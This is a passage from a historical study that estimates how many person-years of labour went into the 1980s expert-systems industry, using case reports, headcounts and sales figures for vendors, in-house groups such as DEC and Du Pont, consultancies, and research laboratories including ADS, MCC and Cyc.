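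Adding the programmers who worked on products, 15 at Teknowledge and 5 at Carnegie Group, gives technical shares of about 48% and 65%. Allen guessed that Inference earned 60% of its money from licences and 40% from services, which gives a technical share of just over 40% by the same method. The $150,000 and the numbers of product programmers are assumptions, and Teknowledge's share would be lower if some of its service income came from teaching.

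Teknowledge's layoff is a partial check. The company cut 30% of its jobs when it closed its direct sales operation. If most of those jobs were in sales and marketing, these departments had employed around a quarter of the staff. Managers, trainers, clerks and support staff could easily have made up another quarter, which would again leave about half for technical work.

Half is therefore a fair estimate of the technical share for the whole group, with a range of 40% to 65%. The smallest firms may have had a higher share, since a company of five people is likely to consist mostly of programmers. Half of 9,300 person-years is about 4,650 technical person-years, with a range of roughly 2,800 to 8,000. The central estimate is about three times the figure for the Lisp machine makers.

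Only a small part of that work went into creating the shells. Four people built ART between spring 1984 and its launch later that year, although one of them, Chuck Williams, had been working on the ideas since 1979. Feigenbaum told the same meeting that Teknowledge had spent $1 million developing a shell when it could have licensed EMYCIN from Stanford. At $100,000 per person per year, that is about ten person-years.

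Keeping a shell on sale probably took more labour than inventing it. By 1989 Inference had versions of ART for personal computers, two kinds of IBM machine and DEC's VAX. After IntelliCorp bought MegaKnowledge's shell, its programmers re-engineered 90% of the code to fit IntelliCorp's other products. Even if each of the Gang of Four spent 100 person-years creating, rewriting and converting its shells, the total would be less than a fifth of their roughly 2,150 technical person-years. Most of the rest probably went into systems for particular customers, such as Inference's program for American Express, whose first prototype had 520 rules and took six months.

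## Case reports of in-house groups and consultancies

Most evidence about in-house groups comes from case reports, in which a company described what its expert systems did, often through the manager in charge. These reports usually give the number of systems or the money saved, and only sometimes the number of people.

Companies organised the work in two main ways. Some, such as DEC, had a central group of specialists who built and maintained systems for everyone else. Others, such as the chemical company Du Pont, taught ordinary employees to build small systems for their own jobs.

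### DEC's central group

DEC's customers could choose from a wide variety of computer parts, and some orders included incompatible parts or left out necessary ones. Technical editors checked each order by hand, which had become a bottleneck. XCON took over this job, completing each order and working out where each part should go in the cabinets.

*R1 And Beyond*, Polit's article based on a 1983 talk by a DEC employee, recounts that John McDermott and several associates at Carnegie-Mellon University developed XCON in 1979. They delivered it to DEC in 1980 with about 750 rules, and DEC formed a group to look after it. Most of the group were engineers with no expertise in AI, and none of them knew the programming language McDermott had used. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie-Mellon before they could manage alone. By then XCON had about 1,000 rules, and it later grew to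 2,500.

Every new DEC product could require new rules, so the work never finished. A commenter on Software Memories who worked on the transfer to DEC recalled that adding rules tended to send the program into an endless loop. Somebody then spent hours finding the cause before running into the next loop. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

DEC had few AI specialists at first. One early group, which built systems for other departments, had four AI professionals, and Polit's own group had six. To get more people, DEC set up a training programme that took about a year, with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship at a university or in one of DEC's own AI groups. Polit says the programme was meant to produce people who could support DEC's systems, not AI researchers.

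By February 1988 DEC's AI staff had grown greatly, and over 400 people were moving to a new AI Technology Center in Marlboro, Massachusetts, according to *mgmt memo* (1988), an internal newsletter. The centre had five main groups. One built systems, including XCON, for DEC's factories, and another built them for the engineers who serviced customers' machines. A third developed AI products for sale, a fourth advised customers and a fifth did the marketing. A small research group was also moving in.

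The newsletter describes the centre as newly formed, but Polit had described an organisation with the same name several years earlier. Most of the 400 were probably already working on AI elsewhere in DEC before 1988. The figure leaves out some AI staff in California, Europe and Japan.

Only the first two groups were strictly in-house, since the others served customers. If all five were the same size, each had about 80 people, so about 160 people worked on DEC's own systems. This is compatible with the 1989 count of 59 technical staff, who only did maintenance.

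If DEC's AI staff grew by the same percentage each year, from 10 people at the start of 1981 to 400 at the start of 1988, they worked about 740 person-years in that time. Growth by the same number of people each year would give almost twice as many, but the small groups that Polit describes suggest a slow start. From 1988 through 1992, a guess of 300 people on average would add 1,500 person-years. The total would then be about 2,200, with a range of roughly 1,700 to 3,400.

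Two-fifths of that total, or about 900 person-years, went into systems for DEC itself. The other 1,300 belong with the software vendors, which raises the vendors' total from 9,300 to about 10,600.

### Du Pont's part-time builders

Du Pont began its programme in October 1985 under Ed Mahler, its program director for AI. According to Rounds in *Small tailored expert systems for private companies*, Mahler's group gave employees a two-day course on the basics of expert systems, ways of collecting knowledge, and how to use one of a few shells for personal computers. The trainees already knew how to use the computers. Back in their jobs, they wrote small systems for suitable problems they came across, so the specialist was also the knowledge engineer.

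Mahler told Rounds in April 1987 that Du Pont had trained about 800 people, who had written hundreds of simple systems, and that about 50 people took the course each week. At that rate, training 800 people would have taken 16 weeks, but the programme had been running for 18 months, so the courses must have started slowly or run irregularly.

The courses took very little labour. Training 800 people for two days each took about seven person-years, assuming 230 working days a year. A DEC trainee spent more than a hundred times as long in training as a Du Pont trainee.

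Du Pont doesn't seem to have published how much time its 800 trainees spent building expert systems, which matters more than how many were trained. If each spent 5% of their working time on it, or about one day a month, together they supplied 800 × 0.05 = 40 person-years of work a year. Counting them as 800 full-time developers would then overstate their work by a factor of 20.

Spending 5% of working time is below the OECD manual's threshold of a tenth of a year, so a statistician who applied it strictly could leave out all of Du Pont's builders, even though they produced more systems than many full-time groups.

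The number of systems provides a check on the 5% assumption. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, from about 1987, reports that Du Pont had 200 systems in use and expected to have 2,000 by 1990. That was roughly one system in use for every four people trained, so many trainees probably never built anything that lasted. If a small system took one person a month, the first 200 took about 17 person-years. The 5% assumption gives 30 person-years up to April 1987, which is reasonably close given that both figures are guesses.

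The two methods' estimates differ more over a longer period. If Du Pont did reach 2,000 systems, building them at a month each would have taken about 170 person-years. If the number of part-time builders rose to 2,000 by the end of 1990 and stayed there for two years, 5% of their time would come to about 490 person-years. The second figure includes time spent on maintenance and abandoned projects, but neither includes Mahler's own staff.

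Almost everything published about Du Pont's programme came from Mahler, who also claimed an annual return of about 700%. He had good reason to make the programme sound impressive, so the true number of useful systems may be lower than reported.

### Headcounts from other companies

Some companies mixed the two approaches. At Sperry, which made the Univac computers, a central group paid other divisions to try the technology. *Sperry Univac Pioneers Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walker, 2023) describes the programme from the point of view of the man who planned it. The group had 16 "missionaries", as Walker calls them, whose job was to persuade the divisions to take part. After two years, more than 100 pilot projects were under way, 350 programmers were learning the new tools on them, and Sperry had 50 projects for customers.

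If the 350 programmers gave a quarter of their time to these projects, Sperry had the equivalent of about 100 full-time staff, including the central group. If staffing grew steadily to that level over two years, the total would be only about 100 person-years. Sperry had approved a plan to spend $250 million over five years, which at $100,000 per person-year would have paid for 2,500 person-years. Most of that work never happened, so budgets announced at the start of a programme are a poor guide to how much labour it used.

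Walker wrote more than 35 years later, and his account isn't fully reliable. He says Burroughs bought Sperry in late 1987 and ended the programme, but the takeover was in 1986. He also says the marketing staff loved the new products, but Edward Feigenbaum, who sat on Sperry's board, told the Computer History Museum that the salespeople were unable or unwilling to sell them. Feigenbaum said the company gave up after about three years.

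Ingersoll Rand, a machinery maker, trained fewer people than Du Pont but for longer. Rounds reports that about 450 managers attended a two-hour introduction between September 1986 and February 1987. About 65 employees then took four days of training, in two sessions a month apart. By April 1987 they had finished two systems, with about 700 and 1,500 rules, and were working on about a dozen smaller ones. Rounds chose Ingersoll Rand and Du Pont because few other companies had introduced the technology so systematically.

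The biggest gap in the headcounts is IBM. Time reports that Herb Schorr took charge of the company's AI projects in 1984 and that it had 50 expert systems running about three years later. Schorr expected the number to double each year. He gave no headcount then or at a Computer History Museum meeting in 2018, where he said that he had left the job after about two years and that his memory was fuzzy. Paul Harmon told the same meeting that his newsletter had devoted several issues to IBM and others to DEC. The IBM issues list the company's applications and would be a good place to look for staff numbers.

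| Company | Date | People reported | What the figure covers | Full-time equivalent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEC | February 1988 | over 400 | AI staff moving to Marlboro, including marketing | 400, of whom about 160 on internal systems | DEC |
| DEC | 1989 | 59 | technical staff maintaining internal systems | 59 | Senator |
| Sperry | about 1987 | 16 and 350 | central group, and programmers in training | about 100 | Walker |
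| Du Pont | April 1987 | about 800 | employees who had taken a two-day course | about 40 | Rounds |
| Ingersoll Rand | April 1987 | about 65 | employees who had taken four days of training | about 3 | Rounds |

The full-time equivalents for Sperry, Du Pont and Ingersoll Rand depend on the assumed shares of working time. The people in the third column did such different work that a total would be meaningless.

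Many more companies had AI staff. *Who's Who in Artificial Intelligence* (Kernoff, 1986) lists 38 companies and laboratories that were recruiting them, including Boeing, Texas Instruments, General Motors, Lockheed and Kodak. The list doesn't show how many AI staff each had or wanted, or how many would work on expert systems. It is also incomplete, since it omits the defence and machinery company FMC, whose military AI work is profiled in the same directory.

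At American Express, only the employees who worked alongside Inference's engineers belong in this layer.

The British evidence is also mostly about systems. Butler Cox Foundation's *Expert Systems in Business* (1987), a London consultancy's report for its member companies, includes Rolls-Royce, British Gas and the credit-card company TSB Trustcard in a sample of users. It describes what their systems were for but doesn't give the size of the teams. For Japan, the report draws on surveys by JIPDEC and by ICOT, which ran the Fifth Generation project. Those surveys are a more promising source of Japanese staff numbers than accounts of individual companies.

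### Consultancies

Large accounting and consulting firms also built expert systems. Arthur Andersen had a partner in charge of its worldwide AI practice, and Arthur D. Little had an AI centre. But a consulting practice has no fixed size, because staff move between projects, and an AI project may need ordinary programmers for most of its duration.

The accounting firms also used expert systems themselves. Coopers & Lybrand built a tax-planning system, ExperTAX, for its own accountants. According to Rounds, Peat Marwick wrote a system of about 4,500 rules to help its auditors check the files of banks' customers. Auditing specialists built it with a shell, without knowledge engineers, so the firm's AI consultants may have done only a small part of its work on expert systems.

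Some consulting work on expert systems produced no systems. Three named consultants spent up to half a year on the Butler Cox report, interviewing 58 organisations and 24 suppliers, for a total of at most 1.5 person-years.

Small consultancies are even harder to trace. Members of Sperry's central group started one called PEAKSolutions, which Walker says completed 39 of its 40 customer systems in five years before going bankrupt. He doesn't say how many people worked there. If each system took a person-year, eight people could have built all 39 in that time.

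Butler Cox counted at least 100 suppliers of expert-system products in western Europe and well over twice as many in the United States. The American figure is about three times the number of vendors assumed in the estimate for software firms, but it includes hardware makers and general software houses, many of which probably had only a few people working on expert systems.

If the vendor total omits about 130 of these American suppliers, and each had five such people at its peak, they add about 1,950 person-years at the earlier rate of three person-years per peak employee. Ten large consultancies with 30 people each would add another 900, for a total of roughly 2,900. Both staff sizes are guesses, and the total could plausibly be anywhere from 1,000 to 6,000 person-years.

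### Did two-thirds of the Fortune 500 use expert systems?

A common claim, whose origin is unclear, is that about two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies used expert systems in the 1980s. It rarely comes with a date or a definition of "used". If it is right, around 333 large companies had people working on the systems.

Butler Cox sent its members a questionnaire in 1987 and received 104 replies. Of these companies, 13% had an expert system in operation, 62% had one at the pilot, experimental or development stage, 15% were thinking about it and 10% had done nothing. The share that "used" expert systems was therefore 13% or 75%, depending on whether experiments count. The two-thirds figure for the Fortune 500 is much closer to 75%, which suggests that it counts experiments too.

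The comparison is imperfect, because Butler Cox's members were not the Fortune 500. They had joined a research service on information technology, and those interested in expert systems were probably more likely to reply. American companies may have been further ahead, but there is no obvious reason why five times as many of them would have had working systems.

The two-thirds figure, even if correct, doesn't measure how many people were involved. The table shows the totals for groups of 2, 10 and 50 people, assuming that each group grew steadily from nothing at the start of 1983 and shrank steadily back to nothing by the end of 1992. This is equivalent to five years at full size.

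| People in each group at the peak | Total people, 65 companies (13%) | Person-years | Total people, 333 companies (two-thirds) | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130 | 650 | 670 | 3,300 |
| 10 | 650 | 3,300 | 3,300 | 16,700 |
| 50 | 3,250 | 16,300 | 16,700 | 83,300 |

The highest total, 16,700 people, is more than a hundred times the lowest and can be ruled out. At $100,000 each, that many people would have cost about $1.7 billion a year, but the market researchers whom Butler Cox cites put American spending on expert systems in 1986, excluding government investment, at between $400 million and $1 billion.

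### Why the published cases can't be averaged

The published cases are as unrepresentative as the vendors' records, because companies mostly published their successes and larger groups had more to publish. *The Rise of the Expert Company*, a 1988 book by Feigenbaum, Pamela McCorduck and Penny Nii, describes many corporations that saved money with expert systems. Feigenbaum had helped found Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, so he had a commercial interest in the subject.

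Suppose there are 100 companies. One has 400 people working on AI, nine have 20 each, and the other 90 have one each. The average is 6.7 people per company. An author looking for impressive stories would probably choose the ten companies with the most AI staff, which average 58. Applying that average to all 100 would overstate the workforce almost ninefold.

Butler Cox's research shows a similar gap. Its consultants wanted to talk to users, so most of the 58 organisations they interviewed were using expert systems or intended to. Among the companies that answered the questionnaire, seven in eight had no system in operation.

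Rounds gives the best description of what happened at an ordinary company. If anyone there worked with shells, usually one person or a few had become intrigued and were experimenting, often in their own time. This makes two people a more realistic size for a typical group than ten. It also means that some of the work never appeared in any company's accounts.

Secrecy caused some errors in the other direction. Software Memories recalls a United Airlines employee telling a small conference in 1984 that the airline had built its own system for pricing flights and was gaining over $100 million a year from it. Its writer thought the speaker had made a mistake, though others took him seriously, and United didn't let anyone discuss the subject in public again for a long time. Companies with very valuable systems had good reason to keep quiet about them. These companies were probably far fewer than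 those with failed pilots, but their groups may have been large.

### A rough total

A better estimate uses different group sizes for different kinds of company. DEC's internal groups had about 160 full-time equivalents, Sperry about 100 and Du Pont about 40, an average of 100. The estimate below assumes that ten of the Fortune 500 had groups of that average size. The other group sizes are guesses, and the numbers of companies come from applying Butler Cox's percentages to the Fortune 500.

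| Kind of company | Number | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest groups | 10 | 50 | 100 | 300 |
| Others with a working system | 55 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Pilots and experiments only | 310 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Total people at the peak | 375 | 930 | 2,450 | 5,890 |

In the 1980s the Fortune 500 included only industrial companies, which left out banks, insurers and airlines. Adding half as many people again for them seems reasonable, because they were keen users of expert systems but the computer and defence companies with the biggest AI groups were already on the list. European spending was about a fifth of American spending in the estimates that Butler Cox cites, so Europe adds another fifth. Japan is left out for lack of numbers.

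Assuming the in-house groups spent five years at full size, the central estimate of their work is about 22,000 person-years, with a range of roughly 8,000 to 53,000. The ten largest groups account for half of the difference between the low and high estimates, so staff lists from IBM, Boeing and General Motors would narrow the range more than a survey of small users. Adding consultancies brings the central estimate to about 25,000 person-years, well above the combined total for Lisp machine makers and software vendors.

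The technical share was probably higher than at the vendors. In-house groups didn't need a sales force, and part-time builders at Du Pont count only for the hours they spent building. But central groups also had managers, trainers and people like Sperry's missionaries, who worked to win over colleagues. If three-quarters of the work was technical, with a range of 60% to 85%, the total is about 19,000 technical person-years. At most companies, technical staff wrote rules for their employer's problems using tools that somebody else had designed. Walker says the aim of Sperry's plan was to apply existing tools and not to do research.

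## Records of commercial research laboratories and consortia

Some private employers paid people to do AI research. Phillips attributes this partly to a decline, starting in the late 1970s, in AI funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. University researchers looked to industry instead, and some set up research centres inside large corporations.

This layer covers anyone in private employment whose stated job was AI research. Many of these people worked on vision, speech or robots and had little to do with expert systems, so the layer is broader than the expert-systems industry.

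### Advanced Decision Systems

Brian McCune and three colleagues left Systems Control, a contract research firm near Stanford, in late 1979 to start Advanced Decision Systems (ADS) with Edison Tse, who came from a Stanford engineering department. Each founder put in $10,000, and the company never took outside investment. McCune told the Computer History Museum that they wanted to do research and development, not to go public or even to make money.

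Most of ADS's early work was for DARPA and other parts of the government. Its first project was a system for identifying ships from blurred radar images. The program picked out features in the image, combined them into larger parts of a ship, and ranked possible matches from a library of known ships. ADS reused this basic design two or three dozen times over 12 years. In 1981 it began building RUBRIC, a system based on EMYCIN that found relevant documents in large collections of text. McCune described the company's contracts as applied research and prototypes (categories 6.2 and 6.3 in Pentagon budgets), which fall between basic research and finished products.

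McCune gave no headcount for ADS, but he said that its revenue peaked at a little over $20 million, apparently in the late 1980s. At $100,000 of revenue per employee, ADS would have had about 200 people. *Booz Allen & Hamilton Inc*, a company profile probably from the 1990s, gives sales of $814 million and 5,600 employees for the consulting firm that bought ADS in 1991, or about $145,000 per employee. At that rate, ADS would have had about 140 people. A peak of 170 is a reasonable middle estimate.

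The estimate depends almost as much on how ADS grew to that peak. If ADS added the same number of people each year, from five at the start of 1980 to 170 at the start of 1989, its staff worked about 790 person-years over that period. If it grew by the same percentage each year, they worked about 420. An average of 150 people from 1989 through 1992, including those who moved to Booz Allen, would add 600. The total is therefore about 1,200 person-years, with a range of 700 to 1,700 to allow for the uncertain peak and for staff who left after the sale.

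An early headcount would narrow this range considerably. A good place to look for one is McCune's article in *AI Magazine* Vol. 2 No. 2 (1981) on AI research at the company, then called Advanced Information and Decision Systems. In 1986 the company was hiring in eight areas of AI, more than any other employer in Kernoff's table of recruiters, which is some evidence of late growth.

Some of ADS's technical staff did not do research for the whole period. In 1986 a small team began looking for a commercial product among about 25 prototypes. It rewrote RUBRIC in C, and in 1988 ADS spun the project off as a company, Verity. McCune recalled that every new employee then wanted to create the next Verity, and the core research group kept shrinking. The estimate does not include Verity's staff, because McCune's revenue figure excludes spin-offs.

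### Who paid for MCC

MCC, the research consortium that settled in Austin, began operations in January 1983 under Bobby Inman, a retired admiral and former director of the National Security Agency. American computer companies feared Japan's Fifth Generation project, and in 1984 Congress passed a law that let them do joint research without the risk of antitrust suits. Lenat told the Computer History Museum that about 20 companies each paid $2–3 million a year, which gave MCC $40–50 million. He said MCC took no government money until its last few years. Inman's background had led many people to assume that the government was funding it.

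The consortium's budget of $45 million a year supports the view that the 400 researchers and $500 million sometimes credited to Cyc were totals for the whole consortium. That budget works out to about $112,000 a year for each of 400 people, a believable figure for a research organisation, and to about $500 million over eleven years.

AI was a small part of MCC. Kernoff describes four programmes, on chip packaging, software development, chip design and computer architecture. The architecture programme was the most ambitious, and its four projects covered AI, parallel processing, databases, and making computers easier to use.

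If MCC's 400 people were spread evenly, each programme had about 100. If the architecture programme had 150 and a quarter of them worked on AI, that makes about 40 people, or about 340 person-years from mid-1984 through 1992. The range is roughly 200 to 700 person-years, because the ease-of-use project also included work on understanding ordinary language, which many people would count as AI.

MCC's owners lent it scientists and engineers, which creates another risk of double counting. DEC, Boeing and Sperry, three of the 21 owners Kernoff lists, had their own AI staff, so a researcher on loan from DEC could appear in both DEC's and MCC's figures.

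### How Cyc's staff worked

Lenat thought expert systems failed outside their narrow fields because they lacked everyday knowledge. In 1984 he and Mary Shepherd began writing that knowledge down by hand for Cyc, which he saw as a way to more general AI. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) explains the method using an encyclopedia article on coke, the fuel.

The staff first put the article's facts into a frame, a record with labelled slots for properties such as colour and ingredients. They moved any fact that applied more widely to a more general frame, such as one for all industrial processes. Then they added facts the article's author had assumed readers would know, such as that half a piece of coke is still coke, and that nobody runs an industrial process unless the product is worth more than the materials.

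The staff also wrote down the inferences that some articles required between sentences. For example, a reader who learns in one sentence that Napoleon died and in the next that Wellington was sad has to infer that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. Finally, the staff listed questions that a reader of the article should be able to answer. If Cyc got one wrong, they added the missing fact or method of reasoning.

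A small group of AI researchers planned to treat about 400 very different articles in this way. From 1988 to 1993, between 10 and 50 lightly trained "knowledge enterers" would add the remaining 30,000 or so, mostly by copying and editing existing entries, for example turning the entry for pewter into one for a similar alloy. Most of the articles were one paragraph long. Assuming a pace of one paragraph a day, Lenat and colleagues estimated that this stage would take about 150 person-years, an average of 25 people over six years.

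### How many people worked on Cyc

The Cyc project did not go to plan, and Lenat and Guha (1990) still expected to need another five years. Five years later, Lenat (1995) put the effort since 1984 at "a person-century", an average of about nine full-time people.

The figure of 100 person-years may be too low. The staff had entered about a million statements by hand, which at that figure would mean more than 40 per person every working day. They also had to design the language, the editing tools and the reasoning software. Lenat mentions "dozens of knowledge enterers", though some of them may have been part-time or stayed only briefly.

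Later totals are consistent with this. In about 2002, Stanford Magazine reported that Cyc had taken 600 person-years and $60 million. By then the project belonged to Cycorp, which Lenat spun out of MCC at the end of 1994. Stephen Reed, a Cycorp employee, wrote in 2005 that the company had had about 50 staff since he joined in 1999. If Cycorp grew from 25 to 50 people between 1995 and 1999 and stayed at 50, it used about 325 person-years by mid-2002. That would leave 275 person-years for the project's time at MCC, an average of 26 people.

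Cycorp's website gives a much larger figure, $100 million spent on Cyc in the decade before the mid-1990s. At $100,000 per person-year, that would be 1,000 person-years. The figure is also higher than Stanford Magazine's total for a period almost twice as long. The same page says that Lenat launched Cycorp in the 1980s, although the project was then part of MCC, so its account of these years is unreliable.

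Work on Cyc through 1992 probably totaled about 150 person-years, with a range of 80 to 220. Even the highest figure is a twentieth of the 4,400 person-years that the claim of 400 researchers implies.

### Corporate and contract laboratories

SRI International, a contract research institute in Menlo Park, California, is the only big laboratory with a usable headcount. Kernoff says its AI Center had a permanent staff of almost 40. The figure may be several years older than the 1986 directory, but the centre was about the same size in 1980, when it had 42 researchers in seven areas of AI.

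Only six of those 42 worked on expert systems, and the rest worked mostly on vision, robotics and language. The six included Peter Hart and Richard Duda, whom Kernoff's directory lists as contacts at the vendor Syntelligence. If SRI was typical, only a small share of the laboratories' AI researchers worked on expert systems, although that share probably rose during the boom.

Schlumberger opened an AI laboratory in 1980 at Fairchild, a subsidiary in Palo Alto. In a recruiting advertisement, the laboratory described itself as one of the world's premier industrial AI centres but didn't give its headcount. Hughes Aircraft advertised its AI centre near Los Angeles, also without a headcount. IBM, Xerox, Texas Instruments and BBN, a contract research firm in Massachusetts, had AI researchers too. The sizes of these groups can only be guessed until someone finds staff lists in the companies' archives.

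The estimate below assumes that Schlumberger, IBM, Xerox, Texas Instruments and BBN each had about as many AI researchers as SRI, which is the best available guide. It excludes the Xerox and Texas Instruments staff who designed Lisp machines, because the first layer already includes them.

There were also many smaller groups. Judging by their names, at least 14 of the employers in Kernoff's table of recruiters were private research laboratories, including SRI and Schlumberger. The others included laboratories at General Motors, General Electric, GTE and Hewlett-Packard. The table can't have been complete, so 20 smaller groups seems a reasonable estimate. The estimate of ten people per group is a guess.

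| Group | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at each of six large laboratories | 25 | 40 | 80 |
| Researchers at each of 20 smaller ones | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Total researchers at the peak | 250 | 440 | 880 |
| Person-years, at eight years of full strength | 2,000 | 3,500 | 7,000 |

The laboratories are assumed to have spent eight years at full strength, compared with five for in-house groups, because some, such as SRI, were already near full size in 1980, and because research groups didn't depend on expert-system sales the way vendors did.

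### Checking a laboratory's size from its publications

Researchers' papers can help where staff records are missing. The simplest check is to count the different people who gave a laboratory as their address in papers published over two or three years. This gives a minimum, since some researchers publish nothing in that time.

Comparing the people who published in two different years gives an estimate of a laboratory's size. Suppose 20 people from one laboratory published in 1985 and 18 in 1986, with nine publishing in both years. Half of the 1986 group had also published in 1985, so the 20 people who published in 1985 were probably about half of the laboratory, which would then have about 40 people. In general, the estimate is the number of people who published in the first year multiplied by the number who published in the second, divided by the number who published in both.

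The method assumes that everyone is equally likely to publish and that nobody joins or leaves. In practice a few people publish every year, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. Staff turnover makes the overlap smaller and the estimate too high. Trying the method first on SRI, where the true number is roughly known, would show which error is larger.

Cyc shows the risk of counting only authors. The three overview articles from 1985, 1990 and 1995 have four different authors in total. The 1995 article thanks six more people by name, which brings the total to ten, and then adds "and others". People who entered knowledge all day had little reason to write papers, so a count based on publications includes the researchers who led the project but misses much of the labour.

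Secrecy causes a bigger problem at defence contractors. A classified project to track submarines inspired ADS's radar system. Edward Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum that the project took place at Systems Control because Stanford didn't allow classified research. Somebody who spent five years on such a project might have published nothing about it, so a low count of authors at ADS or Hughes would be weak evidence of a small staff.

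Laboratories also changed their names. Schlumberger's group was called FLAIR until 1985, when it became part of a new centre called Schlumberger Palo Alto Research. Searching for only one name would miss half of the decade, but treating the two as separate laboratories would count many researchers twice. ADS's change of name causes the same problem.

Lists of research teams can also overstate the number of researchers. In 1980, several of SRI's 42 researchers worked in more than one of its seven areas, so adding up the people in each area gives 56.

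### Total for the layer

ADS, MCC's AI project and the other laboratories total about 5,000 person-years, with a range of roughly 3,000 to 9,000. That is about half the 10,600 for software vendors and a fifth of the 25,000 for in-house groups and consultancies.

The technical share of the work was higher in this layer than in the others. The estimates for MCC and the laboratories consist mainly of researchers. ADS also had managers and office staff, but it had no factory and sold little besides contract work. If 85% of the work was technical, the layer supplied about 4,300 technical person-years, with a range of roughly 2,200 to 8,500. The vendors, including DEC's commercial AI groups, supplied about 5,300 if half of their work was technical. The two layers are much closer in technical work than in total employment, and this layer could easily have supplied more technical work than the vendors.

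Much of the research money came from the armed forces, so the same work can appear in both a company's records and a government budget. Inknowvation's *Counter-Deception Support for Expert Systems* records a Navy award of $549,952 to ADS for work on protecting automated decision-making from deception. At $100,000 per person-year, the award paid for about five and a half person-years. The people who did that work were on ADS's payroll and are already in its total, so adding an estimate based on the Navy's research spending would count them twice.

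Hughes is a similar case, because the company and government contracts supported its AI centre equally. If the centre had 40 researchers, an estimate based on government spending would count about 20 of them a second time. MCC's income came from its members' budgets, so estimates based on corporate spending risk the same double counting. A member that paid $2.5 million a year was funding about 25 people in Austin, who should not also be counted as its own AI staff.

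## Estimates from sales figures

Sales figures can help estimate the staff of companies that left no headcounts. The estimates for Inference and several smaller vendors come from dividing each firm's sales by a typical revenue per employee. Applying the same method to the sales of a whole market also covers small firms that nobody wrote about.

### Revenue per employee

Sales per employee have to be estimated from firms whose revenue and headcount are known for about the same year. Tech Monitor reported sales of about $20.5 million for Teknowledge, which comes to roughly $100,000 for each of its 200 employees. But the sales are for the year to June 1987, and the headcount is from early 1988. If the staff averaged only 170 people during the fiscal year, sales per employee were about $120,000.

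Symbolics took in more per employee. Graylin and colleagues give its revenue for fiscal 1986 as $101.6 million from products and $12.6 million from services, or about $160,000 for each of roughly 720 employees. A hardware maker's revenue per employee should be higher, since part of the price of a computer pays for components that other companies made.

Young companies took in far less per employee. INPUT's *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985), a market-research report, profiles five small AI software firms. Together they had 282 employees and about $10.3 million in revenue, or $37,000 per employee. INPUT estimated all the revenue figures but IntelliCorp's, since that company had to publish its accounts.

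| Company | Fiscal year | Revenue | Employees | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelliCorp | to June 1984 | $2.1 million | 83 at year-end | $25,000 |
| Teknowledge | to June 1984 | $2.3 million | 90 | $25,000 |
| AICorp | to March 1984 | $4.0 million | 60 | $67,000 |
| Teknowledge | to June 1987 | $20.5 million | about 200 | $103,000 |
| Symbolics | to June 1986 | $114.2 million | about 720 | $159,000 |
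| Symbolics | to June 1988 | $81.1 million | about 675 | $120,000 |

At $100,000 of sales per employee, the five firms would have had only 103 people, little more than a third of the true number. Investors' money paid the rest of the staff. IntelliCorp took in about $2 million in fiscal 1984 and lost $2.2 million before tax, so it spent about $4.2 million. It grew from 17 to 83 people during the year, and if it averaged 50, it spent about $85,000 per person. Spending is therefore a better guide to staff numbers than sales, but few private firms disclosed it.

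The same profiles break down staff by job, which the press reports do not. In October 1984, 52% of Teknowledge's 105 employees worked in software services, customer support, and research and development. The rest worked in marketing, sales and administration. This is close to the estimate that about half of the vendors' work was technical. At AICorp, 59% of the staff had the same kinds of job, but more than half of that 59% did customer support.

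### Harmon's estimate of the tool market

Paul Harmon's newsletter published a yearly estimate of American sales of expert-system tools. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) describes the method. Harmon asked vendors about their sales, customers and number of employees, talked to companies that used the tools, made some discreet telephone calls and looked at other published estimates. He then adjusted the data until they were roughly consistent. He thought the overall picture was correct, though not any single number, and said his past figures had usually turned out a little high.

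Harmon had promised the vendors anonymity, so he didn't print their headcounts. If his notes survive, they would be better evidence than the sales figures.

| Income of American tool vendors ($ million) | 1988 | 1989 | 1989, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tools for personal computers | 11 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Mid-sized tools | 22.5 | 23.5 | 30 |
| Mainframe tools | 11 | 22 | 22 |
| Tools written in Lisp | 20 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
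| Tools for one kind of problem | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Consulting, at 30% of tool income | 20.3 | 24.2 | 26.1 |
| Total | 87.8 | 104.7 | 113.1 |

At $100,000 per employee, $104.7 million in 1989 implies about 1,050 people.

The last column corrects what looks like a mistake in the newsletter's printed table. The newsletter's text gives sales of mid-sized tools as $23.5 million in 1988 and about $30 million in 1989. The printed table lists these amounts under 1989 and 1990, probably because somebody entered them one column too late. The printed 1990 total of $131.1 million is also wrong, since its parts, $108.5 million for tools and $32.6 million for consulting, add up to $141.1 million. The 1990 figures were only projections, so they aren't a sound basis for counting staff.

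The allowance for consulting is doubtful too. Harmon's text recommends adding 35% to 40% of a vendor's tool income, but the table adds 30%. Using 40% would raise the corrected total to about $122 million, or 1,220 people. Even 40% seems low for Carnegie Group, where custom work brought in more than twice as much as everything else in 1990.

The table leaves out ready-made expert systems, Lisp itself, and consulting by ordinary software houses. Harmon assumed that the software houses earned more than $20 million from expert systems in 1989, with Arthur Andersen earning the most by a wide margin. That would pay for at least 200 people, close to the 300 assumed earlier for the large consultancies at their peak.

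Ovum, a research firm in London, produced figures about twice as high as Harmon's. Doubling his 1989 total gives about $210 million, enough to employ about 2,100 people. Harmon suspected that Ovum had overlooked discounts and site licences, which let a customer use many copies of a tool for one negotiated price. If he was right, the vendors never received the extra money and couldn't have paid staff with it.

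The company records imply that American vendors employed about 1,300 people in 1989. About 500 of them worked for the Gang of Four, 100 for Gold Hill and AICorp (not counting AICorp's staff who worked on Intellect), and 700 for the sixty vendors without headcounts. The last figure assumes that those sixty were at half their peak size on average. The total is much closer to Harmon's estimate than to Ovum's, and it supports the assumption that most of the missing vendors were tiny.

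### The Lisp machine market

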